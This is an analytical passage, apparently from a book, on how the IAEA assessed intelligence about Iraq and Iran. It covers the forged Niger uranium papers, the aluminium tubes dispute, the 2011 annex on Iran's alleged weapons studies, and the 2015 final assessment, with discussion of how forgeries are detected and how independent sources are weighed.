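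A visit that finds nothing also does political damage, though it did little in Iraq. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq nuclear verification office, described this in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series by PNNL, an American government laboratory. His teams followed tips to many places that had nothing to do with a nuclear programme. Since they could go anywhere at any time, they just recorded that a capable factory was doing nothing wrong. Under ordinary safeguards, the agency would have to demand a special inspection, and a bad tip could do it much more damage.

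### The Niger papers

One of the most important tips was that Iraq was buying yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, from Niger. The inspectors tested this tip without visiting a site.

The CIA issued three reports on the alleged uranium deal between October 2001 and March 2002, all based on information from one foreign intelligence service, which many news reports identified as Italy's. The second included what it called verbatim text of the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* reports that the CIA told Vice President Cheney's office in February 2002 that the information lacked crucial details, and that the State Department's intelligence bureau found the claim not credible in March. The British government nevertheless said in a public dossier on 24 September that Iraq had sought significant quantities of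 uranium from Africa.

The papers behind the reports surfaced on 9 October 2002, when a journalist from the Italian magazine Panorama gave copies to the American embassy in Rome. Her source, an Italian man, wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. A CIA chronology of April 2003, attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, describes what happened next. The embassy sent the papers to the State Department, whose analysts doubted them and offered copies to the CIA. Nobody delivered the copies, and the CIA did not press for them. In January 2003 the same analysts wrote to the CIA twice that they thought the papers were forgeries. A CIA officer discovered only then that the agency did not have the papers.

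It is less clear who forged the documents. The Independent reported a claim from Western intelligence that a badly paid African diplomat had sold them to Italian intelligence for a few thousand dollars, and that the Italians had passed the information to Britain, which passed it to the United States. Britain denied this and said it had not seen the papers until 2003.

#### How long the IAEA waited

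On 19 December 2002 the State Department published a fact sheet accusing Iraq of leaving its efforts to buy uranium from Niger out of its weapons declaration. The IAEA told a US congressman that it asked for the evidence immediately afterwards and received an answer on 4 February 2003, 47 days after the fact sheet. Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*, which carries an account by Hersh, dates the first request to September, after the British dossier, which would make the wait more than four months. The CIA chronology mentions a request from Baute on 6 January but notes that he had asked before. The accounts may therefore refer to different requests, and about seven weeks is the shortest wait that fits the IAEA's statement.

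On 28 January, before the IAEA had given its opinion, President Bush said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned that Saddam Hussein had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In October, the CIA had persuaded the White House to cut a similar line from a speech. A week after the address, American diplomats told the IAEA that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims.

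The IAEA received the documents themselves partly because of a misunderstanding. The CIA had sent copies in the original language to the American missions in Vienna and New York, with a note saying that the information could go to the inspectors. Diplomats took this as permission to hand over the documents. If they had only read out the talking points, Baute would have had an account of a contract but no letterheads or signatures to examine. The CIA's own analysts received a translation on 7 February, but according to the chronology it did not convey the errors of format and grammar that gave the forgery away.

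#### What gave the forgery away

Baute was travelling between capitals with ElBaradei when the papers arrived. He said that once he could spend a couple of hours on them, it was obvious they were wrong.

One letter, dated 10 October 2000, bore the name of Allele Habibou as foreign minister of Niger, an office he had left in 1989. According to CNN (2003), it was written on paper from a 1980s military government. Another letter was supposedly from President Tandja Mamadou, but CNN's sources called the signature "childlike" and clearly not his.

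A book passage on the quotation website 911plus lists more errors. The October letter had a postmark of 28 September, so it had apparently been received before the date written on it. Another letter referred to agreements made a year after its date. The president's letter cited the constitution of 1965, although Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. These details have weaker support than the minister's signature, which several newspapers reported independently of the book.

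After those two hours, the IAEA made further checks before announcing its conclusion. It obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared the form, format, contents and signatures with those of the papers. It questioned Iraq, which said that an official had toured African countries, including Niger, in February 1999 and suggested that the trip might have started the reports. It also consulted outside experts. Niger's officials told The Independent that they had not seen the papers until its reporter showed them copies, so the agency may have made its comparison without revealing what it held.

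On 3 March the IAEA told the United States that the papers were forgeries. On 7 March, a month after the handover, ElBaradei told the Security Council that they were "not authentic" and that the specific allegations were unfounded. He promised to follow up any new evidence, and said there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990 (IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*).

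"We fell for it," an American official said in a press report republished by Global Policy Forum. The CIA's internal brief of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), accepted the IAEA's finding that the Niger documents were not authentic and noted that the United States had expressed concern about them when it handed them over.

#### Why other governments missed it

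In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger and believed it was true. American analysts could reasonably have taken this as corroboration. On 4 March 2003 they learned that France had relied on the same forged papers. ElBaradei said that "a number of States" had provided documents on the deal, but documents from several states were not necessarily independent evidence.

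Baute wondered how the forged papers had got past so many people before they reached him. He believed that analysts had shaped their work to please the level above them, at a time when governments expected proof that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme. The CIA chronology suggests another cause, that the analysts had not looked at the originals. The State Department's analysts did see them and were suspicious at once, so American intelligence had the skill to detect the forgery.

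### Checks on a document

The Niger case suggests five checks that an inspectorate can make on any document a provider gives it, though a more careful forgery could have passed most of them.

| Check | Question | Fault in the Niger papers | How a careful forger could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the story fit what inspectors already know? | Up to 500 tons of yellowcake for a country that already had a large stock, from mines that foreign companies controlled | Claim little and stay close to known facts |
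| Form | Do the paper, layout and language match genuine letters of the same period? | Stationery from a government that had long since fallen | Copy a recent genuine letter |
| Signatories | Did these people hold these posts, and do the signatures match? | A minister out of office for 11 years and a crude presidential signature | Look up the office-holder and trace a real signature |
| Dates | Could the events have happened in this order? | A postmark earlier than the letter | Work from a calendar, or leave out the dates |
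| Chain of custody | Who has held the document, and how did each person get it? | A seller asking for money | Sell it to a service that will not name its source |

Checking whether a document's content is plausible is a weaker test than it looks. Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, but the IAEA inspected that stock every year, so a secret supply would still have been useful to a secret programme. An odd purchase is a reason to examine the papers more closely, but it does not prove them false.

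A forger can also avoid detection by leaving out details. Common Dreams (2009) made this point about a disputed document on Iran's alleged weapons work, since every security marking, date and named office is another chance to make a mistake. Because a vague document will fail fewer checks than a detailed one, inspectors should give it less weight. They should not say a document has passed a check if it lacks the details needed to carry out that check.

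To check a suspect letter's form and signatures, inspectors need genuine letters for comparison. Niger could supply them because it was not the country under inspection, although it had its own reasons to deny the sale. If the only genuine examples are in the inspected state's archives, that state can refuse to hand them over or alter them first.

Even a perfect forger cannot easily fake the other evidence that a real event would leave. A sale of 500 tons of uranium needs miners, barrels, trucks, a ship and a payment, and each should leave its own records. The United States checked for this kind of evidence after a related report. In November 2002 two sources told American naval investigators in Marseille that Niger's president had sold uranium to Iraq and that it was sitting in barrels at the port of Cotonou in Benin. In February 2003 an American official examined the warehouses there and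 found cotton.

Baute's own test was to compare a claim with what he called the coherent picture. By 2002 his office knew Iraq so well that it could usually tell whether a defector's story was new or fifteen years old. A new claim that contradicted everything else deserved more investigation, and he wanted his staff to ask from the start where the flaw in it might be. The test depends on how good the picture is. The IAEA also had a coherent picture of Iraq before 1991, but its inspectors had built it from the sites Iraq chose to declare.

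### The tubes and Powell's presentation

On 5 February 2003 Powell presented the American case to the Security Council. He left out the Niger deal because the CIA had raised doubts about it while his staff were preparing the speech. He did include aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy abroad, which he presented as likely parts for centrifuges, and satellite pictures that he said showed Iraq cleaning up sites before inspectors came.

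The tubes were real, and Iraq had broken UN sanctions by trying to buy them, but their purpose was disputed. They were 81 millimetres across and made of a high-strength alloy, and Iraq had asked suppliers for very tight tolerances, so each tube could differ only slightly from the specified size. Centrifuges need that precision because they spin so fast. Iraq said the tubes were for copies of a conventional rocket, which raised the question of why a rocket needed such precise tubes.

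The IAEA brought in a team of centrifuge manufacturing experts. Inspectors confirmed that Iraq was making such rockets and traced the tolerances through design papers, purchase records, committee minutes, samples and interviews. Iraqi engineers had set the original figures before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, the project stalled for long periods, and successive committees changed the specifications to try to improve it. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the tubes were not likely to be related to centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the considerable redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

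Much of this evidence came from Iraq, which had lied in its earlier declarations. But Iraq would have found it hard to invent records going back more than fifteen years that agreed with the rockets, the samples and the accounts of separate witnesses. The IAEA used the same method to check carbon fibre and magnets. It found that the carbon fibre Iraq had tried to buy did not match what centrifuges needed, and that none of the magnets Iraq had declared, in twelve designs, would fit directly into a centrifuge bearing. ElBaradei was more cautious about a magnet production line that Iraq had ordered in 2001, because Iraqi engineers probably knew how to make suitable magnets. He said that monitoring would continue.

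According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the Council on 14 February that the pictures Powell had presented as evidence of cleaning could be interpreted differently. Trucks at an army depot might be removing banned shells, but depots also routinely move permitted munitions. Inspectors could look inside the buildings and take samples, but they could not prove what a truck had carried weeks earlier. It was easier for them to test the claim about the tubes, because the tubes, the rockets and the engineers were still there.

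The American government did not accept the result. After ElBaradei's report, a senior State Department official said it was too early to consider the question of the tubes settled, and Powell cited new information that Iraq was still seeking nuclear components.

### Why the findings did not stop the war

ElBaradei reported his findings on the Niger papers and the tubes to the Council twelve days before the invasion. He said that after three months his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. On 16 March Cheney said on television that the IAEA was wrong.

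On 9 March Rice made the administration's case against relying on the inspectors, saying that the IAEA had missed Iraq's programme in 1991, 1995 and 1998. Blix, who had run the agency for most of that time, accepted that the safeguards system had been inadequate before the Gulf War, but said that member states had designed it and that the CIA had not known about the undeclared plants either. The 1995 charge apparently referred to the discovery that Iraq had tried to make a bomb quickly in 1990 and 1991, an attempt that was long over. Blix did not know what the 1998 charge referred to. Rice's argument justified caution about any finding that cleared Iraq, but it did not change the fact that the contract was forged.

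Blix could not say whether Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had not accounted for everything it had once made, and he had nearly asserted that some anthrax remained but decided that the evidence was not compelling. He warned governments not to treat "not accounted for" as meaning "existing". Penketh reported in The Independent that Blix thought it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that Iraq had weapons (Penketh (2003), in *Blix*). But when inspectors say they do not know, each government is free to rely on its own assumptions. Blix's inspectors had also found a real violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which they judged to be banned.

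The findings had more effect on the rest of the Council. On 24 February France and Russia, with Chinese support, had circulated a memorandum stating that there was no evidence of banned weapons and proposing stronger inspections. According to Blix, most Council members wanted inspections to continue. The United States and Britain then invaded without the Council's explicit authorisation. Inspectors who can influence a Council vote still cannot restrain a powerful government that has decided to act without one.

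The chapter *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* argues that US officials never seriously considered that the inspections had succeeded, because the United States had treated Iraq as its leading "rogue state" since the early 1990s and had been committed to removing Saddam Hussein since the middle of the decade. The author admits that the documentary record is incomplete. The argument explains well why the Niger claim survived so many doubts, but it explains less well why the French, who opposed the war, believed the same forged papers.

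Blix argued in *The Importance of Inspections* (2004) that, with more time, the inspectors would have visited every site that intelligence agencies suspected and found no weapons, which would have made the war harder to launch. He had been less confident a year earlier, when he told *Arms Control Today* that much would probably have remained unaccounted for and that the Council might have tired of the effort and let its guard down. Both things could have happened. A longer list of sites without weapons would have weakened the case for war in the Council, but Cheney had already dismissed inspections as useless in August 2002, before they began.

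### What the postwar searches and inquiries showed

The occupying forces questioned large numbers of Iraqi scientists, officials and soldiers and offered rewards for information about weapons stores, but nobody led them to one. By the end of May 2003 Blix had concluded that the weapons did not exist. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led search organisation, later reported finding no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad after 1991.

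The IAEA reached the right conclusion about Iraq's nuclear programme and reported it before the war. UNMOVIC had a weaker claim to have been right. Blix wrote that the inspectors "at least did not get it wrong", which is accurate because they had refused to say that the missing weapons existed. He admitted that even in March 2003 they could not rule out that the weapons existed.

Some American analysts had also been right about particular claims. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the African uranium reports "highly dubious" in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the main American assessment of Iraq's weapons. But the bureau thought Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear weapons capabilities, so even the best-known dissenters overestimated Iraq's nuclear effort.

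In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee faulted the CIA for failing to obtain and examine the Niger papers until well after they became available, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*. In 2005 a presidential commission reported that the CIA had decided in March 2003 that all its original reporting on the deal was unreliable because it rested on the forgeries. Neither inquiry examined how politicians had used the intelligence, and the Senate committee did not publish a report on that until 2008. British officials continued to say they had separate, reliable intelligence about Niger, but they never released it.

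The forgery also did lasting damage to intelligence sharing with the IAEA. In the 1990s the agency had slowly persuaded its members to let it use information from intelligence services. A colleague who had worked with Baute on the Niger papers told him in their recorded conversation that the agency was now "back fighting that battle again". She thought this unfair, since the agency's staff had shown they could recognise a false document.

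## How the IAEA judged the Iran file, 2005 to 2015

In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about a large collection of documents that seemed to come from secret weapons research in Iran. The state was the United States, according to a Common Dreams article (2009). The agency called the collection the alleged studies documentation. It included videos and more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, and it covered three projects. One concerned green salt, a uranium compound that a plant can turn into either feed for enrichment or uranium metal. Another concerned tests of high explosives. The third concerned fitting a new payload into the re-entry vehicle of the Shahab 3 missile, the part that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.

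In 2003 and 2004, IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had experimented with undeclared nuclear material from the late 1970s into the 2000s, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). A smuggling network had also given Iran a 15-page paper on turning uranium into metal and shaping it into hemispheres, which could form a bomb's core. Iran said it had not asked for the paper.

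But a state can hide enrichment without designing a bomb, and the agency's usual methods reveal little about design. Material accounts and environmental samples can detect uranium and plutonium, but not drawings, calculations or explosives tests that use no nuclear material. Inspectors caught a false declaration in North Korea with their own measurements of waste, but they depended much more on documents and witnesses to assess Iran's alleged bomb design.

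### What the agency could show Iran

In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed on a plan for settling the open questions. By February 2008 they had dealt with six of them, and the alleged studies were the largest matter left. The IAEA (2008) reported that Iran was reluctant to discuss the studies but agreed to do so at a meeting in Tehran on 21 and 22 April.

Between February and May the agency showed Iranian officials electronic versions of documents and asked for explanations. In a 117-page presentation on 14 May, Iran accepted that some of the names of people, places and organisations were correct, but called the documents "forged" and the data "fabricated". It objected mainly to their form and format, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

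Iran and the agency disagreed less about what the missile papers would mean if they were genuine. The agency had asked experts from states that had not supplied the information to help it work out what the new payload could be. They compared six possibilities (biological, chemical, high explosive, electromagnetic pulse, satellite and nuclear) with details in the documents, such as the payload's mass and size, its detonators and a test sketch with a 400-metre shaft. They ruled out chemical weapons and the other non-nuclear payloads that a designer might want to explode in the air. The agency reported that Iranian officials agreed in May 2008 that the information, if true, would amount to a nuclear weapon programme. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the papers were genuine.

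Iran said it could not prove the documents false without copies. In June, ElBaradei (2008) explained in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. He wanted the providers to release the papers that would not help anyone build a bomb, including some that supposedly linked the three projects. In September he publicly called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them.

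He did not give the providers' reasons for refusing. They probably wanted to protect their sources, and some pages may also have contained weapons information that no government wanted in circulation. The second reason is weaker for copies going to Iran, which would learn nothing from papers its own engineers had written, but it would still apply if the papers were false or if Iran published them. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, wrote to ElBaradei that the United States had not handed over originals because it had no authenticated document, according to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*.

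Iran won sympathy on this point. An American diplomatic report, WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA293* (2009), describes how Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia, which spoke for the non-aligned states on the Board, criticised the governments that would not let the agency share the papers with Iran. The complaint had substance, because the agency had exposed the Niger papers as forgeries by comparing their letterheads and signatures with genuine ones, and Iran was asking for the chance to do the same.

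But Iran could have answered many of the agency's questions without copies of the documents. In August 2008 the agency asked it to mark which parts of them were correct and which were invented. The agency also asked to see original letters that Iran admitted existed, interview people named in the documents and visit three civilian workshops. Iran refused or did not reply. It said that some answers would reveal information about its conventional weapons and missiles, which was a reasonable worry for a state that other governments were threatening with attack. The agency offered to arrange protection for such secrets, but from August 2008 Iran stopped discussing the subject substantively.

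### What the agency meant by "credible"

On 8 November 2011 the agency sent its Board a report with an annex on 12 areas of possible weapons work. The agency explained in five paragraphs of the annex why it found its information "overall, credible".

The IAEA first held several meetings with the state that had supplied the alleged studies documentation, asking where it had obtained the documents and what forensic tests it had run on them. This was the agency's most direct check on authenticity, because it concerned the chain of custody and signs of tampering, but the state had done the tests itself. The agency did not publish the answers or report any forensic tests by its own staff. An examiner can check an electronic file's dates, software and signs of editing, but has no ink or paper to test. Iran argued that anyone could have altered the files.

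The agency's main argument against forgery was the size and complexity of the collection. Six engineering groups had written many of the reports on the missile project and had used commercial software to test at least 14 successive designs of the payload chamber against the stresses of launch and flight. The agency studied these reports at length and found that they agreed with one another. The collection also included routine letters of the kind that a real project produces. The agency concluded that the collection was "not likely" to be the result of forgery.

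The consistency of the engineering is good evidence against a wholesale fake, because a forger would find it very hard to invent so much without a mistake. It is weaker evidence against a partial fake, because someone with genuine papers from a conventional missile project could have added or changed the few pages that pointed to a nuclear warhead and left most of the engineering consistent. The agency took this possibility seriously enough in 2008 to ask Iran where the information "may have been modified".

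Iran's own admissions helped a little, because they showed that whoever wrote the papers knew the names of real people and organisations. An Iranian engineer would know these names, but so might a foreign intelligence service that had studied Iran's military industry.

The agency made its own inquiries, independently of the intelligence provider. The most productive concerned a foreign explosives expert who, a member state said, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The agency met him, read his publications and confirmed through three separate routes that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. His official task was to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and he also lectured on the physics of explosions. One of his publications helped the agency confirm the size of a steel chamber at the Parchin military site and when Iran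 built it. The agency concluded that the chamber could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of explosives.

The agency also interviewed a member of the smuggling network in 2007, who said that Iran had received information on the design of a nuclear explosive. It found papers by Iranian researchers on fast detonators, which Iran admitted making. Such checks can establish that a person was in the country or that a device existed, but they cannot authenticate a particular document, because a skilled forger would build a false story around real people and machines.

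Satellite images were useful only once the agency knew where to look. Iran let inspectors visit Parchin twice in 2005, but they had chosen the areas to visit from the images then available, and those areas did not include the building with the chamber. When member states later gave the agency the location, commercial satellite images were consistent with the information.

Finally, the agency compared everything it had and found that the people, organisations, dates and technical details were consistent. In particular, a member state had described a 2003 experiment with a hemisphere of high explosive whose dimensions fitted the space the missile engineers had for their new payload. The match is strong evidence that both accounts were true if they had separate origins, but not if one author had seen the other account, because he could have copied the numbers. The agency did not say whether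 the same state had supplied both.

The agency also took into account that Iran had often admitted to nuclear sites only after others had found them, and that in late 2003 and early 2004 Iran had completely cleared a military research site in Tehran where the agency suspected weapons work. This record was a reason to distrust Iran's denials, but a poor guide to whether any given document was real, because a government with missile secrets also has reason to be evasive.

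Only the questions about forensics and sources, and the argument from the collection's size, directly addressed whether the papers were authentic. The other steps tested whether the pieces were consistent with each other and whether some of the events had happened. The agency's wording was accurate on this point, since it called the information credible but did not call the documents genuine.

### How many sources ten states make

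The agency wrote that more than ten member states had given it information beyond the alleged studies documentation, including purchase records, travel details, financial records and papers on safety arrangements and explosives manufacture. The number of states strengthens the evidence only if they obtained their information independently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency thinks a weapons project is as likely as not, and that each report is four times as likely to appear if the project is real as if it is not. One report raises the chance that the project is real to 80 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to about 94 per cent. Ten independent reports would raise the odds to more than a million to one in favour. But if ten states each send a report and all of them are repeating what two informants said, the chance is still about 94 per cent, and if they are all relying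 on one file, it is 80 per cent.

The agency had reason to check whether reports from different governments shared a source, since several had passed it the claim about Niger's uranium. In 2011 it described its sources as independent but did not explain how it had checked. Some of the information probably was independent. If an Iranian company tried to buy high-speed switches in one country and cameras in another, each government would have its own records. But most such equipment also has ordinary uses, so the best-supported information was often the least incriminating.

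For the claims that pointed most clearly to a bomb, the annex usually cited one or two states. One state described the 2003 explosives experiment. Two states reported that Iran had modelled the core of a nuclear device on computers in 2008 and 2009. One state reported work on capsules for a neutron source that could start the chain reaction, and another said that Iran may have tested them. The state that had provided the alleged studies documentation also supplied a paper on safety arrangements for a nuclear test. Another state confirmed that these arrangements matched those used in real tests. The match showed that the paper was realistic but added no evidence that it came from Iran.

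In a statement that Iran Watch published as *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran said that the United States had supplied all but one of the "alleged studies" documents. The IAEA had written in 2008 that the documents it showed Iran seemed to come from several sources over different periods. Both statements could be true, because the United States could have collected the documents from several places. The IAEA would then still depend on the US account of how it got them.

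The evidence could not all have come from one laptop stolen from an Iranian official in 2004, as IRNA, Iran's state news agency, claimed in 2011. Such a laptop could not have contained reports of computer modelling in 2008, and it cannot account for the IAEA's own interviews. *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* (2011), published by IRNA, called the file fake. IRNA's better point was that the annex closely followed earlier American intelligence on what happened after 2003. According to the annex, member states reported that senior Iranian officials had stopped the main project late in 2003. The United States had reached the same conclusion in its 2007 intelligence assessment. If American intelligence was behind both, their agreement is not additional evidence.

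### ElBaradei and Amano

Under ElBaradei, the agency reported regularly on the alleged studies, listed documents it had shown Iran, and in February 2008 briefed member states on its analysis of the missile payload. But he would not endorse the documents. In June 2008 he told the Board that the agency was still trying to establish whether they were authentic. He added that, apart from the smuggling network's paper on uranium metal, the agency had no information that Iran had designed or made the nuclear parts of a weapon.

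In September 2009 the French and Israeli foreign ministries alleged that ElBaradei had left key information out of his latest report, according to CCTV's *IAEA refutes accusations of withholding inf. on Iran's nuclear activities* (2009). ElBaradei called this "politically motivated and totally baseless". He said the Board had received all the information that had passed the agency's critical assessment. That left open the possibility that staff had drafted other judgements. On 17 September the IAEA repeated in its *Press Statement* (2009) that it had "no concrete proof" that Iran had or had ever had a nuclear weapon programme.

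His own staff were divided. In October the website of the Institute for Science and International Security published excerpts from an unpublished paper by the agency's Safeguards Department. Common Dreams, which was sceptical of the alleged studies documents, described a serious conflict over them inside the agency. It argued that the department had only suspicions about recent years, but reported that the department, relying heavily on those documents, believed Iran had run a weapons programme in 2002 and 2003.

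Amano succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. In September 2011 he told the Board that he would soon set out the reasons for the agency's concerns in more detail, so that all member states would be fully informed. He did so in the November annex, which went to the Board as a restricted document. The Board made it public ten days later.

The annex did not contradict ElBaradei's 2009 statement, because information can be credible without being concrete proof, and Amano did not claim to have proof. The evidence had also changed since 2008, when the agency could not show Iran any connection between the uranium and missile projects. Officials later saw documents that linked the two, and the agency had also received reports of work on a neutron source, dummy bomb parts and computer models. ElBaradei might have written a stronger report in 2011 than he had in 2008, though his insistence on authenticity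 suggests that he would still have published less than Amano did.

Amano had a good case for publishing. Iran had not discussed the matter for three years, and some governments on the Board knew far more than others. Publication let states and outside experts examine the agency's reasons. But it also committed the agency to a judgement that outsiders could not fully check, because the documents stayed secret. If a central document had turned out to be false, it would have been much harder for Amano to withdraw his conclusion than for ElBaradei to change his mind in private.

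Iran's supporters also questioned Amano's motives. IRNA wrote that he had ignored Russian and Chinese calls for neutrality and had received orders on a visit to Washington the week before. Citing WikiLeaks, it added that he had promised American officials to coordinate his actions with theirs, a claim that refers to American diplomatic cables from 2009, the year he took office. IRNA had an obvious interest in discrediting him. If it described the cables accurately, they show how American diplomats understood their dealings with Amano, and they are a reason to ask whether he was more willing than ElBaradei to publish what Washington wanted.

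The cables do not show that Amano changed his staff's findings. The leaked excerpts are evidence that the Safeguards Department had reached much of its view of events in 2002 and 2003 while ElBaradei was still in charge. A diplomat's account of Amano's loyalties also cannot establish whether an Iranian engineer wrote the missile reports. WikiLeaks' *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA82* (2009), another American report from that year, records a senior safeguards official, Herman Nackaerts, speaking cautiously on this point, saying that the alleged studies, "if true", seemed to have military connections.

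### Getting answers from Iran

Publication did not persuade Iran to cooperate. The IAEA and Iran held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 on how to settle the questions, without result.

In February 2012 the agency asked to see the building at Parchin where it thought the chamber had been. Satellite pictures then showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof and demolishing five other structures nearby. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and crews scraped the ground over a wide area. The annex had described the chamber and the earth bank beside it three months before the request, so Iran already knew what the agency suspected. Publishing those details may have led to the loss of evidence, although the request for access would have warned Iran anyway.

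In November 2013 Iran agreed to cooperate step by step. Of the 18 measures that followed, 15 concerned its declared nuclear programme and three concerned possible weapons work. By July 2015 Iran had completed only one of those three, on detonators.

Iran's incentives changed on 14 July 2015, when it agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal could not take effect until the agency's investigation was over, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. On the same day Iran and the agency signed a timetable, known as the Road-map, for finishing the long-delayed investigation. Iran would provide written explanations by 15 August and answer follow-up questions by 15 October, and Amano would give the Board a final assessment by 15 December.

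On 20 September Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building at Parchin. It was the agency's first visit to that location, according to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015). They found the building empty and recently renovated. Agency staff monitored the collection of environmental samples there and controlled the chain of custody.

Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The samples contained no trace of such chemicals, but they did contain two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been processed, too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. When Iran challenged the agency's satellite pictures with its own aerial photograph, the agency bought new images from other sources. The new images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had stood on the site in the summer of 2000.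 The agency concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's account, and that Iran's work on the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification.

### The results by area

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which Amano sent to the Board on 2 December, returned to the 12 areas of the 2011 annex. The agency did not grade the areas, so the last column below shows how far its conclusions supported the concern it had raised in 2011.

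| Area | Concern in 2011 | Conclusion in 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme management | Military-linked bodies ran a weapons project until late 2003, and some work resumed later | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating such work; later work was not coordinated | Supported up to 2003 |
| Procurement | Attempts to buy fast switches, high-speed cameras and neutron sources | Iran admitted asking about one camera, for conventional use; no new information | Left open |
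| Nuclear material | A project to secure uranium for secret enrichment | The process design was flawed; no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late | Not supported |
| Bomb components | Papers from the smuggling network on uranium metal, and possibly a bomb design | No sign of work directly traceable to those papers | Not supported |
| Detonators | Fast detonators that can fire almost simultaneously | Relevant to a bomb, but with growing civilian and conventional uses | Technology supported, purpose open |
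| Starting the explosion | A system to set off a shell of explosive evenly over its surface, and a large test in 2003 | Relevant to a bomb and to a few other uses; Iran denied any work on hemispheres | Technology supported, purpose and test open |
| Hydrodynamic tests | Explosions around dummy bomb parts, and the Parchin chamber | Evidence did not support Iran's account of the building; the cylinder was no longer there | Left open |
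| Computer modelling | Models of a nuclear device in 2008 and 2009 | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, in incomplete and fragmented work | Supported |
| Neutron source | Work on a source to start the chain reaction | One indicator was weaker than previously thought; Iran denied the work | Left open |
| Preparing a test | Firing trials over long distances and a safety plan | No new information | Left open |
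| Fitting a warhead to a missile | At least 14 designs of a payload chamber | Two of the workshops existed and matched the documents; otherwise no new information | Left open |
| Fuzing and firing | A system to explode the payload in the air or on impact | No new information | Left open |

The agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills and capabilities. It had no credible signs of weapons-related work after 2009, or of Iran diverting nuclear material to such work.

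This was less alarming than the 2011 report, in which the agency wrote that some activities might still be going on. In 2011 inspectors at a Tehran laboratory had also measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium than the 270.7 kilograms Iran declared, but the agency later judged that the amount in question was within the normal uncertainty of its measurements and accounts.

The new checks tended to confirm the basic facts in the member states' information. Iran accepted that the foreign expert had been in the country between 1996 and 2001 but said he had worked only on diamonds. It also confirmed a significant part of what the agency knew about its military research organisations but denied that they had run a weapons programme. The two workshops had the equipment that the documents described. Some details were wrong. The agency had placed the 2003 experiment "in the region of" Marivan, a town in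 western Iran, but later concluded that it had taken place at a site called Marivan.

Evidence about the purpose of Iran's work was harder to assess. The agency noticed that some published Iranian papers shared wording, dimensions and other figures with the computer modelling studies that member states had described. The same people might have written both, or a forger might have taken the figures from the published papers, as critics have suggested about particular documents in the file. After seeing the models and their results, the agency concluded that Iran had done the work. Iran said that such studies had never taken place, and refused to discuss related work on explosives on the grounds that it concerned conventional weapons.

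In its final assessment the agency still called the original collection the "alleged studies documentation" and gave no verdict on its authenticity. Much as in 2011, it weighed the nature, amount and coherence of all its information over time. Its conclusion about a coordinated effort therefore rests partly on facts it had established itself, but more on a judgement that so many connected pieces of information were unlikely to be false. That judgement was reasonable, since the checks the agency could make mostly agreed with the documents. The checks were weakest on the missile warhead and test preparations, where it had learned almost nothing new.

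### How the Board closed the file

On 15 December 2015 the Board voted unanimously to close the investigation. The Board included the United States, which had long accused Iran of weapons work, and Russia, which had objected to the 2011 report. A State Department spokesman said the agency's conclusion was consistent with what the United States had long assessed "with high confidence". The United States had reportedly supplied most of the original documents, so this agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

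The nuclear deal gave the Board a strong reason to close the file while half of the 12 areas were still open. But the assessment does not seem written to please either side. Amano reported that Iran had modelled a nuclear device until 2009 and had obstructed the work at Parchin, findings that Iran denied or resented. He also reported no secret fuel cycle and no sign of recent weapons work, which weakened the case of those who opposed the deal. The political pressure shows more clearly in the timetable, which left the agency little chance to press Iran when its answers were incomplete.

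Iran did not accept the result. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that its scientific studies had always been for peaceful or conventional military uses, and in January 2016 Iran sent the agency its own assessment of the report. The agency had closed the file without seeing Iran's internal records of the project, some of which Israel seized from Tehran in 2018.

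## The dispute over forged evidence against Iran

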